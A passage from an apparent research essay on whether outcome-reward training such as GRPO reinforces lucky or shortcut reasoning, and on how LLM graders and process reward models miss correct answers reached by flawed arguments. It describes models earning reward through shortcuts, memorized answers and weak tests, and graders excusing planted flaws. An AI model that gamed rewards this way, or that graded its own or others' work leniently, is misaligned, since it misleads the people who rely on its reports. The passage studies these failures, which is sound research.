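A better experiment would make each explanation predict a different answer. In the train problem, the model wrote 70 and 25 minutes for the two parts of the journey, which add up to the correct 95. An experimenter could stop the model just before it answers and test two changes separately. The first replaces "25 minutes" with "35 minutes" in the trace. The second moves the arrival from 11:15 to 11:20 in both the question and the trace, which makes the correct answer 100, but leaves the 70 and 25 minutes unchanged.

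| Where the original 95 came from | Answer after the first change | Answer after the second change |
|---|---|---|
| The written steps | 105 | 95 |
| A sound computation the model didn't write down | 95 | 100 |
| Recall of the original answer | 95 | 95 |

The experimenter would have to collect flawed solutions that the model wrote without interference, repeat each test many times, and make the model answer immediately so that it couldn't write new steps.

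Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran a test with predicted answers of this sort, though on correct traces. Their models had to follow a chain of two to six facts about made-up names, which ruled out recall. When they replaced a name in one written step, Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the new name 88.2 percent of the time. When they instead left the text unchanged and patched in the hidden states for the new name, the model gave that answer 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for patches at random positions. On this task, the answers depended mostly on the written steps.

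Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the steps matter. Some of the gap may instead come from patches that didn't fully take effect, since patching the original fact in the question changed the answer only 83 percent of the time.

### What an altered trace can't show

All these interventions create text that the model would not have written, such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the middle of a competent solution, so its reaction may reveal little about how it uses its own steps. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) recommend sampling many continuations and selecting those with the desired property. In decision-making tasks, they found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with this method. They also point out that a model may write a deleted step again.

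An unchanged answer is especially easy to misread. If a model solves a problem in two independent ways, an experimenter can delete either solution without changing the answer, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. The experimenter has to delete both together to see that the answer depended on them.

### When the computation is a collection of heuristics

The same redundancy exists inside the model, even in simple arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. They found many neurons that each respond to simple patterns, rather than a single procedure like the column subtraction that children learn. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others when the first number is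 even. Each makes certain answers slightly more likely, and together they favor 158.

About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance, and 91 percent of those neurons fitted a recognizable rule. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

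It is hard to say whether this counts as valid reasoning. A rule that the result lies between 150 and 180 leaves 31 possible answers. If every rule were a strict constraint, enough of them together could leave only one number, and the conclusion would follow logically. But the rules work more like weighted votes. Some neurons fail to respond when they should, and a wrong answer can get more support than the correct one. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had enough relevant neurons, but on average they supported the correct answer slightly less strongly than when it got a problem right.

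A sum of votes isn't an argument, so it can't be valid or invalid. It makes more sense to ask how often it gives the right answer and over what range of problems. By a reliabilist's standard, using heuristics to get 158 doesn't by itself make the answer lucky. But a correct answer that barely wins the vote may be lucky if slightly different numbers would have produced a wrong one.

The experiment covered only short sums with numbers up to about 1,000, on models from 2024 or earlier. Even if larger models do arithmetic the same way, their written solutions could still be valid, because validity depends on whether each line follows from the ones before. The heuristics affect only how often a model gets a line right. Likewise, a proof can be valid even if its writer recalled 7 × 8 = 56 from memory.

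## What rewarding only the final answer does to flawed reasoning

Over many problems, outcome rewards should favor sound reasoning, because it reaches the right answer more often. Whether this eliminates flawed reasoning depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates and how often each kind of flawed reasoning succeeds.

### How GRPO scores a rollout

GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each problem and compares them with one another. If R_i is the reward for rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the rollout's advantage is

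$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The advantage replaces the reward in the update described earlier. A positive advantage makes the whole rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If two of eight rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If six of the eight are right, each right answer has +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. A right answer therefore gets a larger advantage when right answers are rarer in its group. If the only right answer in a group of eight is a lucky guess, its advantage is +2.65.

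### Why valid reasoning should gain

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards favor valid reasoning even though nobody checks the steps. Take all the rollouts for one problem. Let c be the share whose reasoning is accurate and complete, α the probability that such a rollout ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for the rest. The mean reward is then

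$$\mu = c\,\alpha + (1-c)\,\beta.$$

In a large group, a valid rollout has an expected advantage of (α − μ)/σ and an invalid one (β − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{valid}]=\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{invalid}]=-\frac{c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If α is greater than β and the group contains both right and wrong answers (otherwise σ would be zero), the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily increases the share of valid reasoning.

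The condition is plausible for most problems, but the proof doesn't depend on what "valid" means. It works for any property that tends to go with right answers. Wen and colleagues replace "valid" and "invalid" with "long" and "short" to explain why traces grow longer during training, even on simple problems that don't need long traces. The proof also works if "valid" is replaced with "uses a shortcut", as long as the shortcut tends to go with right answers.

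### A shortcut that also gains

The theorem groups all invalid reasoning together, which hides differences within it. This example, with invented numbers, separates a successful shortcut from other flawed reasoning.

| Kind of trace | Share of rollouts | Right answers | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 20% | 90% | +0.86 |
| Shortcut | 30% | 80% | +0.66 |
| Other flawed reasoning | 50% | 10% | −0.74 |

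The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.47, and the standard deviation is √(0.47 × 0.53), or about 0.50. Together, the shortcut and the other flawed traces succeed 36 percent of the time. That is far below 90 percent, so the theorem's condition holds, and their average advantage is negative, at −0.22. But the shortcut's own advantage is (0.8 − 0.47)/0.50, or about +0.66, so training makes the shortcut more common.

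Valid reasoning overtakes it later. Suppose each update multiplies the share of each kind of trace by a factor that grows exponentially with its advantage, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. With a step size of η, each update multiplies the ratio of valid traces to shortcuts by

$$e^{\eta\,(0.9-0.8)/\sigma}.$$

At first, valid reasoning and the shortcut both grow at the expense of the other flawed traces, and the shortcut rises from 30 to almost 48 percent of rollouts. The shortcut starts to decline once the mean reward passes 0.8, because its success rate is then below average. Valid reasoning overtakes it soon afterward. But bringing the shortcut down to 10 percent takes about five times as many updates as reaching that crossover, so a developer who stops training early may end up with a model that often uses the shortcut.

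A plain gradient update also weights each kind of trace by how often it appears. The share multiplied by the advantage is 0.20 for the shortcut and 0.17 for valid reasoning, so the shortcut would extend its lead at first.

Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training removes misleading associations, which would widen the gap between valid and invalid reasoning. In this example β rises, from 0.36 to about 0.74 at the crossover, because the least successful flawed traces disappear first, leaving those that usually get the right answer.

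The 90 percent success rate may also be too high. An accurate and complete derivation should almost always end in the right answer, but a model attempting a sound method can make a mistake along the way. If the sound method succeeds only 60 percent of the time, it still beats the 36 percent average for flawed traces and becomes more common at first. But once the shortcut makes up more than five sevenths of the flawed traces, their average success rate exceeds 60 percent, and the sound method starts to become less common. The theorem describes a single update, so the claim of a steady increase holds only if the theorem's condition is met at every update. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail when a model's biases produce right answers.

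### When nothing separates the two

If valid reasoning and the shortcut both always give the right answer, they have the same advantage. In the simple model above, training would eliminate the other flawed traces but keep valid reasoning and the shortcut in their original ratio of 2 to 3. The language model would then always answer correctly but use the shortcut 60 percent of the time.

At that point training on the problem would stop. When every rollout in a group is correct, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage is zero divided by zero. Training programs commonly drop such groups, as Chen, He and Zhao (2026) do in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. A larger group wouldn't help, because its rewards would still all be equal. A trainer has to add problems where the shortcut fails, or grade the reasoning as well.

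### Learning the value of steps from the final score

Another argument for outcome rewards is that learning from a single score at the end can take only modestly more data than learning from feedback on every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove this under certain conditions in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*

They start with a fixed collection of attempts, each with only a total score. The learner looks for step scores that add up to the right totals, and then uses these estimates as if someone had graded the steps. Let J(π) be the true average score of a policy π, meaning a way of choosing each step, and Ĵ(π) its average score according to the estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

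$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, and |𝓡| is the number of scoring rules the learner considers, one of which must be the true rule. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps means the learner needs eight times as many attempts to keep the same bound. That increase is substantial, but the number of attempts needed doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps.

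The assumption is that C, which measures coverage, is not too large. C is the largest ratio between how often π takes a given step in a given situation and how often the policy that collected the data took it. For example, a walk might pass through 20 rooms, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. If the data come from people choosing doors at random, a policy that always follows one route uses each of its doors twice as often as they did, so C is 2. But a random walker follows that whole route only about once in a million walks. Researchers had thought that learning from total scores required data that covered whole routes. Jia and colleagues show that covering individual doors is enough, because different routes pass through the same rooms. A mistake in one door's score would distort the totals for many combinations of doors, and the other scores couldn't offset it in all of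 them.

When a model generates text one token at a time, its state at each token includes everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in their first word never reach the same state afterwards. In discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage they need then becomes essentially coverage of whole trajectories. Their result therefore gives little reassurance about language models trained in this way.

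The theorem also doesn't account for luck. Jia and colleagues define the total score as the sum of the true scores of the steps, so if a grader took marks off for each wrong duration in the train problem, the total would be lower by those marks. An RLVR checker gives the solution full marks because the final answer is right. The theorem compares two ways of reporting the same judgment of the steps, so it doesn't cover a checker that evaluates only the answer.

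Some developers build process rewards without human graders, by continuing a solution many times from each step and measuring how much that step changes the chance of a right answer. Jia and colleagues also prove that, if these estimates are exact, maximizing the rewards leads to the same best policies as maximizing the outcome. That is useful when the outcome captures everything that matters. But if a model abandons a failing derivation and writes down a remembered answer, that step earns a high process reward because it greatly improves the chance of being right.

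### Whether reasoning improves during training

Wen and colleagues also tested their claim experimentally. They were responding to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that models trained with RLVR got more answers right on the first attempt, but that the original models caught up when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce.

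Wen and colleagues replied that many of the original models' later successes came from flawed reasoning. They proposed a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which is pass@N with a stricter definition of success. If D of G attempts have both the right answer and correct reasoning, it is the probability that a random selection of K attempts includes at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

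Suppose four of eight attempts give the right answer, but only one of those four has correct reasoning. The ordinary score for two attempts is the chance that at least one of two attempts picked at random from the eight has the right answer, which is 79 percent. The stricter score requires that attempt to have correct reasoning as well, and it is 25 percent.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, an RLVR recipe. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model had the higher CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because Qwen2.5 came out before that exam and couldn't have memorized its answers. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the original model needed few attempts to find sound solutions, the difference was small. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model did no better.

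Two of the original model's AIME solutions show what the stricter measure excludes. One problem concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola and asks for the greatest number that is less than the square of a certain diagonal for every such rhombus. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would give 960 if worked out correctly. It then misplaced a corner, which halved the result to the right answer, 480.

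The other problem is to find the probability that a randomly colored octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one had been. The correct answer relies on a count of 115 suitable colorings. The model counted 20 with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four, when the correct numbers are 28, 56 and 22. The errors of −8, −16 and +24 cancel, so the total is still 115. That could be chance, or the model may have memorized the answer and made the last count fit.

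Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning in each one three times. They checked some of the hardest cases themselves and reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks, or all three. Repeated checks help less than they may seem to, because the model can make the same mistake each time. Random errors by the judge probably don't explain the gap between the original and trained models, since the original model gave more lucky answers for the judge to accept by mistake, but a bias toward the trained model's style might. The judge's instructions also counted missing steps as errors, so some of the gap may reflect fuller explanations rather than less luck.

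Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training to track when reasoning improved. Among right answers to the training questions, the share with correct reasoning rose from the start, on both easy and hard questions. But on easy questions, a substantial share of right answers still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps, when almost all the answers were right. By then, easy questions provided little training signal, because a group of answers provides none when all of them are right. On hard questions, the share of right answers grew faster than the share of those answers with correct reasoning.

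Other training runs have been less encouraging. In experiments for FAPO, a method that also penalizes flawed reasoning, the flawed share stayed near 30 percent during ordinary training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports on a model that handles images as well as text. Training with outcome rewards alone raised its accuracy from 51 to 54 percent, but the share of responses whose answer didn't match the reasoning also rose, from 6 percent at step 60 to 19 percent at step 140.

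These findings don't directly contradict Wen and colleagues, because a trace with no invalid steps can still be followed by an answer it doesn't support. But they show that better answers can come with less reliable reasoning. The theorem allows this, because a model that can reach the right answer without using its trace gets no extra reward for a trace that supports the answer.

### Hard problems where right answers teach little

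Wen and colleagues report averages over many questions. Chen and colleagues looked at problems on which training made no progress, although the model sometimes got them right.

They trained three small models on mathematics problems and called a problem hard if the model's initial success rate was below 10 percent. A hard problem counted as "unlearnable" if the model produced at least one right answer during training but still succeeded less than 10 percent of the time afterward. They trained each model three times and kept only the problems that fell into the same category in every run.

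| Model | Learnable | Unlearnable | No right answer in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems. The remainder changed category between runs.

Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini rate, from 0 to 5, the reasoning behind the 0.5-billion-parameter model's right answers. Before training, this reasoning was already worse for unlearnable problems than for learnable ones, and the gap widened during training.

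In their published example, the model has to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least 0. The left side is twice the larger of x + y and z, so both must be at most 4. The region is therefore a prism with a base of area 8 and a height of 4, and its volume is 32. The model's solution instead describes a flat square with corners at (0, 0, 8), (0, 0, −8), (0, 8, 0) and (0, −8, 0), two of which have negative coordinates that the problem doesn't allow. It gives the square's area as 256 instead of 128, then multiplies by an eighth without justification and gets 32.

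The rarity of right answers doesn't seem to fully explain why the model fails to learn these problems. Chen and colleagues tested this by reusing earlier right answers so that every group contained one right answer and seven wrong ones. The right answer in such a group has the large advantage of +2.65 calculated earlier, yet the unlearnable problems still lagged behind. Sampling 64 rollouts per problem and training on correct solutions from another source didn't close the gap either, nor did relaxing two limits on how far each update can change the model.

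The parameter updates may help explain why some problems are unlearnable. For each problem, Chen and colleagues calculated the direction in which training on its right answers would move the model's parameters. The directions were similar for easy problems, so progress on one should help with others. The directions for unlearnable problems were unlike those for easy problems, learnable problems and even one another. Training the model on similar problems written by GPT-5, or on smaller parts of the original ones, helped only a little.

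Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents these problems in a flawed way that reinforcement learning can hardly repair. The evidence fits this conclusion, but the poor reasoning after training follows partly from how they defined unlearnable problems. If the model had learned to solve a problem soundly, its success rate would have risen and the problem would no longer count as unlearnable. Among problems that a model still nearly always fails, lucky answers will make up a large share of the successes. The difference between learnable and unlearnable problems before training is more informative, although some of it could be because the learnable problems were already slightly easier.

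The widening gap helps reconcile these results with those of Wen and colleagues. Average reasoning quality can rise because a model improves on the problems it learns, even if its reasoning on others stays poor. The models also ranged from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may have fewer problems of this kind. But size alone is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Wen and colleagues still saw flawed reasoning behind easy answers.

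Training may eventually reinforce lucky answers on the unlearnable problems too. When Chen and colleagues trained for longer, rewards on some of these problems rose sharply while performance on the validation problems fell, which looks like memorization. A model that has memorized an answer can earn the reward for that problem without luck or sound reasoning.

### When the tests reward wrong programs

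A similar problem arises in programming, where the reward usually depends on whether a program passes a set of tests. If the tests are weak, a wrong program can pass. This is a verifier false positive rather than a lucky correct answer, but both cause the same problem in training because they earn the same reward as sound work.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, preregistered an experiment on this, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP dataset. In one version, programs had to pass the original tests, about three per task. In the other, they had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps.

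With the original tests, 8.82 percent of all rollouts earned a reward but failed the larger set. Zhang once describes this as a share of the *rewarded* rollouts, but his other figures imply that about 15 percent of rewarded rollouts failed the larger set. Some of these programs were correct, since the larger set has faulty tests of its own. An audit of all 2,821 cases found that 47.57 percent were wrong, with a 95 percent interval from 36.4 to 60.5, so about 7 percent of rewards went to wrong programs.

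The weak tests did little measurable harm to the model's ability. On tasks outside the training set, the model trained with the larger set of tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The preregistered analysis put the upper limit on this difference at 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. But training improved performance on these tasks by only about two points with either set of tests, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain.

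Zhang also asked whether the models had learned to exploit the weak tests or were just being rewarded for mistakes they already made. If they had learned to exploit the tests, the share of rewards that went to failing programs should have risen during training. That share averaged 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Before this training, the models already produced the same wrong outputs on most of the tasks where such errors persisted. Zhang could also predict fairly well where the errors would occur by testing samples from the original models. During training, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the larger set on tasks he had flagged as leaky, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

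He calls this selection rather than learning, and it is what we would expect from the example with two equally successful methods. A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO does not favor either one within a group. In 11.9 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed the larger set of tests.

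Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found similar patterns during training. He also trained both for 800 steps and again found no growth, but for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, the test had a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four points. Zhang discloses that language models ran the analyses and drafted the paper, although he made the final decisions in the audit himself.

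Zhang's result doesn't show that persistent checker errors are generally harmless. He cites an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives in an arithmetic checker made training stall or collapse, and the damage depended on the pattern of errors as well as their frequency. The late rise in rewards that Chen and colleagues saw is another reason not to extrapolate from short runs. Programs can also be wrong in many ways, and on the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 genuine failures Zhang found were all different programs. A mathematics problem usually has one accepted answer, which is easier to memorize.

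### Changing the problems instead of the reward

If outcome rewards favor whichever method succeeds most often, a trainer may be able to change the favored method by changing the training problems. Pang and Wang (2026) did this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, using puzzles that show a model the code for a function that transforms strings of digits, along with one of the function's outputs. The model has to find inputs that produce that output.

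After training with outcome rewards on puzzles that asked for two inputs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got about 90 percent right on new functions of the same kind. In 85 percent of its traces, it worked backward from the output instead of trying whole strings one after another. On three harder sets of puzzles, however, it worked backward in fewer than half its traces. When the function also changed the length of the string, accuracy fell to 6 percent. In most failures, the model tried one string after another until it ran out of tokens.

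Pang and Wang then made half of the training puzzles reversible, so that each output had exactly one possible input. This made working backward easier. The new puzzles weren't clearly harder, and they looked less like the final test. The retrained model did about as well as before on familiar puzzles. On the harder ones, it worked backward almost twice as often and got many more right, even though training didn't reward the steps themselves.

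Pang and Wang explain this by how many possible inputs each step can rule out. Working backward can rule out many at once, while trying a string rules out only one, so working backward is more likely to finish in time and earn the reward. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' claim that outcome rewards can improve reasoning indirectly. It also shows that the model could reach high accuracy on the training puzzles with a method it soon abandoned elsewhere.

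Trying every string is slow but valid, so the experiment is more about the choice of method than flawed reasoning. The puzzles also made it easy to see which kind of problem would favor the better method, but for ordinary mathematics, a trainer would first have to find out which shortcuts the model uses.

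## Whether graders can catch a right answer with wrong reasoning

A trainer who doesn't know which shortcuts a model uses can grade the reasoning as well as the answer. The grader must then mark down a bad argument even when its conclusion is right. People are too slow and expensive to read every solution, so the grader is usually another language model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses an existing catalogue of such graders' biases. One of them, "fallacy oversight", is ignoring errors in the steps and judging only the final result.

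### Correct answers with planted flaws

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) test whether graders check the reasoning or only the final answer. Their test, Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR), starts from school word problems and competition problems with sound solutions. They damaged either the solution or the question and left the correct answer in place, so a grader that only solves the problem and compares answers will miss every flaw. VAIR has 1,001 items with four kinds of damage.

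| Kind of flaw | What the researchers did | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | Deleted a fact from the question | The question asks how many students are doing homework, and the solution starts from a class of 24 that the question never mentions | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | "24 − 20 = 4" comes before the steps that produce the 20 | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | A solution goes from 40 miles to 25 miles without subtracting the 15 | 228 |
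| Circular reasoning | Had a language model assert the answer in learned-sounding prose | The number of trucks is 20 because it has to be 20 | 256 |

Two control sets have 861 items each, one of sound solutions with right answers and the other of flawed solutions with wrong answers. Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues counted the mark as correct if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got less than 3.

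The test covered nine models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Every model solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5 percent of the sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4 percent of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. But o1 marked down only 25.2 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers, and GPT-5 only 51.6 percent. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4 percent.

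A language model had written the solutions with wrong answers, so graders might have recognised its style rather than its mistakes. Sun and colleagues therefore made 240 new ones in the style of the original solutions. Five of the grading models still marked down between 89 and almost 100 percent of them.

The researchers also recruited 195 American adults online, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions. The participants solved 80.8 percent of the problems and marked down 74.5 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers, a gap of only 6.3 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that people are better at this than most of the models.

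This comparison favors people in two ways. People graded only school word problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which the models did worse. The comparison also leaves out that people wrongly marked down a larger share of sound solutions than any model did, giving full marks to only 83.1 percent. The average of the success rates on sound solutions and on flawed solutions with right answers is 79 percent for people, between 71 and 74 percent for GPT-5, and at least 87 percent for Claude Fable 5. But the gap between solving and grading is still much larger for GPT-5 than for people.

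### Full marks for a circular solution

In one item, Jeff has 60 matchbox vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. In the planted solution, a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" requires the number to be 20. The reasons given are that 20 is the only integer that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars, and that any other number of trucks would not give the collection described.

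GPT-6 Astra gave this solution 3 out of 3. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model treated it as equivalent to t + 2t = 60, which gives t = 20, and dismissed the named principles as unnecessary. Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

The solution omits the equation but states the condition in words: 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. A strict teacher would take marks off because the solution doesn't show how to find the 20. But anyone can check that the condition holds, so the example is weaker evidence of a fooled grader than it first seems.

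A clearer case comes from GPT-oss-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. In the problem, firefighters have raised $2,100 in three hours and want to know how many hours it will take to reach $6,300. The planted solution gives the answer as 9 without working out an hourly rate. The model flagged the missing rate and called the justification incomplete, but still marked the solution correct. Its instructions were to reject any solution with logical gaps, even if the answer was right.

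### Whether the correct answer sways the grader

Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to answer confirmation bias, in which a correct answer makes the grader judge the reasoning as valid. They looked for this bias in the graders' reasoning traces, hidden states, and reactions to a changed answer.

Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, recorded from the graders' traces whether each grader began by solving the problem itself and how it treated the flaw. When the answer was right, graders often solved the problem first, then overlooked or excused the flaw. The excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

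In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the student must find the distance between them. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the answer as 25 without mentioning the 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the omission but excused it, deciding that the student had subtracted the 15 miles "internally", and gave full marks.

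Haiku's sorting of the traces was rough. The researchers labeled 100 traces themselves and agreed with Haiku on 73 percent about whether the grader had solved the problem first, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Haiku was also told to count a grader as solving first only if it then glossed over the student's steps, so any link between solving first and missing the flaw is partly built into the definition.

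Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on GPT-oss-20B's hidden states to tell sound solutions from flawed ones, using only solutions the model had graded correctly. The classifier was right about 89 percent of the time on new solutions that the model had also graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly graded as sound. As the model reasoned about those flawed solutions, the classifier's estimated probability that they were sound rose from about 50 percent to more than 80 percent.

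However, in the classifier's training items, the sound solutions were exactly the ones that the model had accepted. The classifier may therefore have learned to predict the model's verdict, which would make it fail whenever the model accepted a flawed solution. A classifier also trained on such cases did little better than chance on them overall, which supports the idea that the model represented those solutions as valid. But a classifier of this kind detected 84 percent of shuffled solutions, while GPT-oss-20B itself marked down only 23 percent. The hidden states therefore contained some sign that the steps were out of order, which the model's verdicts didn't reflect.

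The researchers used activation patching to test whether the final answer affects the verdict. They took flawed solutions that a model had judged correct, added 1 to the final answer, and copied the hidden states for the wrong answer into a run on the original solution. This changed 52 to 86 percent of the verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" in four open models.

The experiment shows that the answer affects the verdict, but that should be true of any competent grader, since a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution. In one published example, the model rejected the altered solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the excerpt doesn't mention the circular argument. To show that a right answer hides the flaw, the researchers would have to count how often the grader identifies the planted flaw after they change the answer. They could also remove the answer and see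 whether graders catch more flaws.

Sun and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards cause the bias by training models to reach correct answers but not to evaluate arguments. They acknowledge that they didn't test this.

### Whether an omitted step is a flaw

Many teachers would accept Henry's solution, because the missing subtraction is easy to supply and competent writers often leave out such steps. People were close to chance on the items with missing reasoning, which suggests that they too often saw nothing wrong. Results for three open models show how much the kind of flaw matters.

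| Kind of flaw | Marked down by GPT-oss-20B | Marked down by Qwen3-4B | Marked down by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% | 88% | 100% |
| Missing premises | 68% | 63% | 73% |
| Missing reasoning | 41% | 14% | 38% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 23% | 17% | 50% |

The nine leading models also caught most of the circular solutions. Many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

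Most solutions with shuffled or missing steps support their answers once a reader reorders the steps or fills in the subtraction, so they aren't correct by luck. The circular solutions come closest to luck, because many of them offer no real support, and models catch these most reliably. The low overall scores therefore reflect leniency about presentation as well as a failure to notice bad arguments. The test can't show how often graders miss numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64, or pairs of errors that offset each other, because none of the four kinds of damage is designed to produce them.

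The objection is weaker for shuffled steps. The grading instructions included a shuffled solution as an example of a 1, so a model that gave such solutions a 3 failed to follow its instructions. The instructions also warned against logical leaps but gave no example of a missing step. They defined a 3 as answering every part of the question "accurately and completely", which Henry's solution arguably does.

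### How luck gets into the labels for steps

Sun and colleagues tested a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. The model, a 7-billion-parameter one from Alibaba's Qwen team, rejected 94 percent of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68 percent of those with right answers, although scoring steps separately might be expected to make it depend less on the final answer. It caught 91 percent of the circular solutions and 49 percent of those with a missing step.

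Part of the problem may be how developers label the steps used for training. Expert labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps automatically, by having a language model finish the solution several times from each step. The simplest rule labels a step good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Another version scores the step by the share of continuations that do.

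*SCAN* (2025) points out that such labels measure the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. In the train problem, the first error was writing 70 minutes instead of 80. Suppose a model continues from there eight times. Seven continuations correctly add 15 minutes and get the wrong answer, 85. The eighth mistakenly adds 25 and gets the right answer, 95, so the false step enters the training data as a good one. The same happens if the eighth continuation corrects the 70.

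If each continuation from a false step has a 5 percent chance of reaching the right answer, eight independent continuations give that step a 34 percent chance of being labeled good. On a multiple-choice question with five options, where a guess is right 20 percent of the time, the chance is 83 percent. The rule also labels a correct step bad when the step leads into a calculation that the model can't finish.

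*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers compare such reward models with human judgment. The team collected 3,400 solutions by Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged every step correct. The team kept a solution only if three experts agreed, which excluded about 30 percent, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

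The test also requires a grader to find the first wrong step or accept the solution. The grader's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a grader that accepts everything gets zero. Math-Shepherd's reward model averaged 31.5 across the four problem sets, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, both prompted as graders. A reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5.

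Those models are now old, but researchers still use the test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a reward model trained on automatic labels.

ProcessBench also contains natural examples of flawed positives. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of the right-answer solutions to school word problems and 51.8 percent of those to the hardest olympiad set. In all, 521 solutions have a right answer and a wrong step, but another 1,700 flawed solutions have wrong answers. A grader that can solve the problem can tell from the wrong answer that those contain an error, so the overall score is a weaker measure of its ability to catch a right answer with wrong reasoning.

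Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tried to correct the automatic labels. They had a language model check whether each continuation that reached the right answer openly corrected the step being labeled, and they counted those that did as failures. They then trained the reward model in several rounds, replacing a step's label with the model's score whenever the two differed by more than a set amount.

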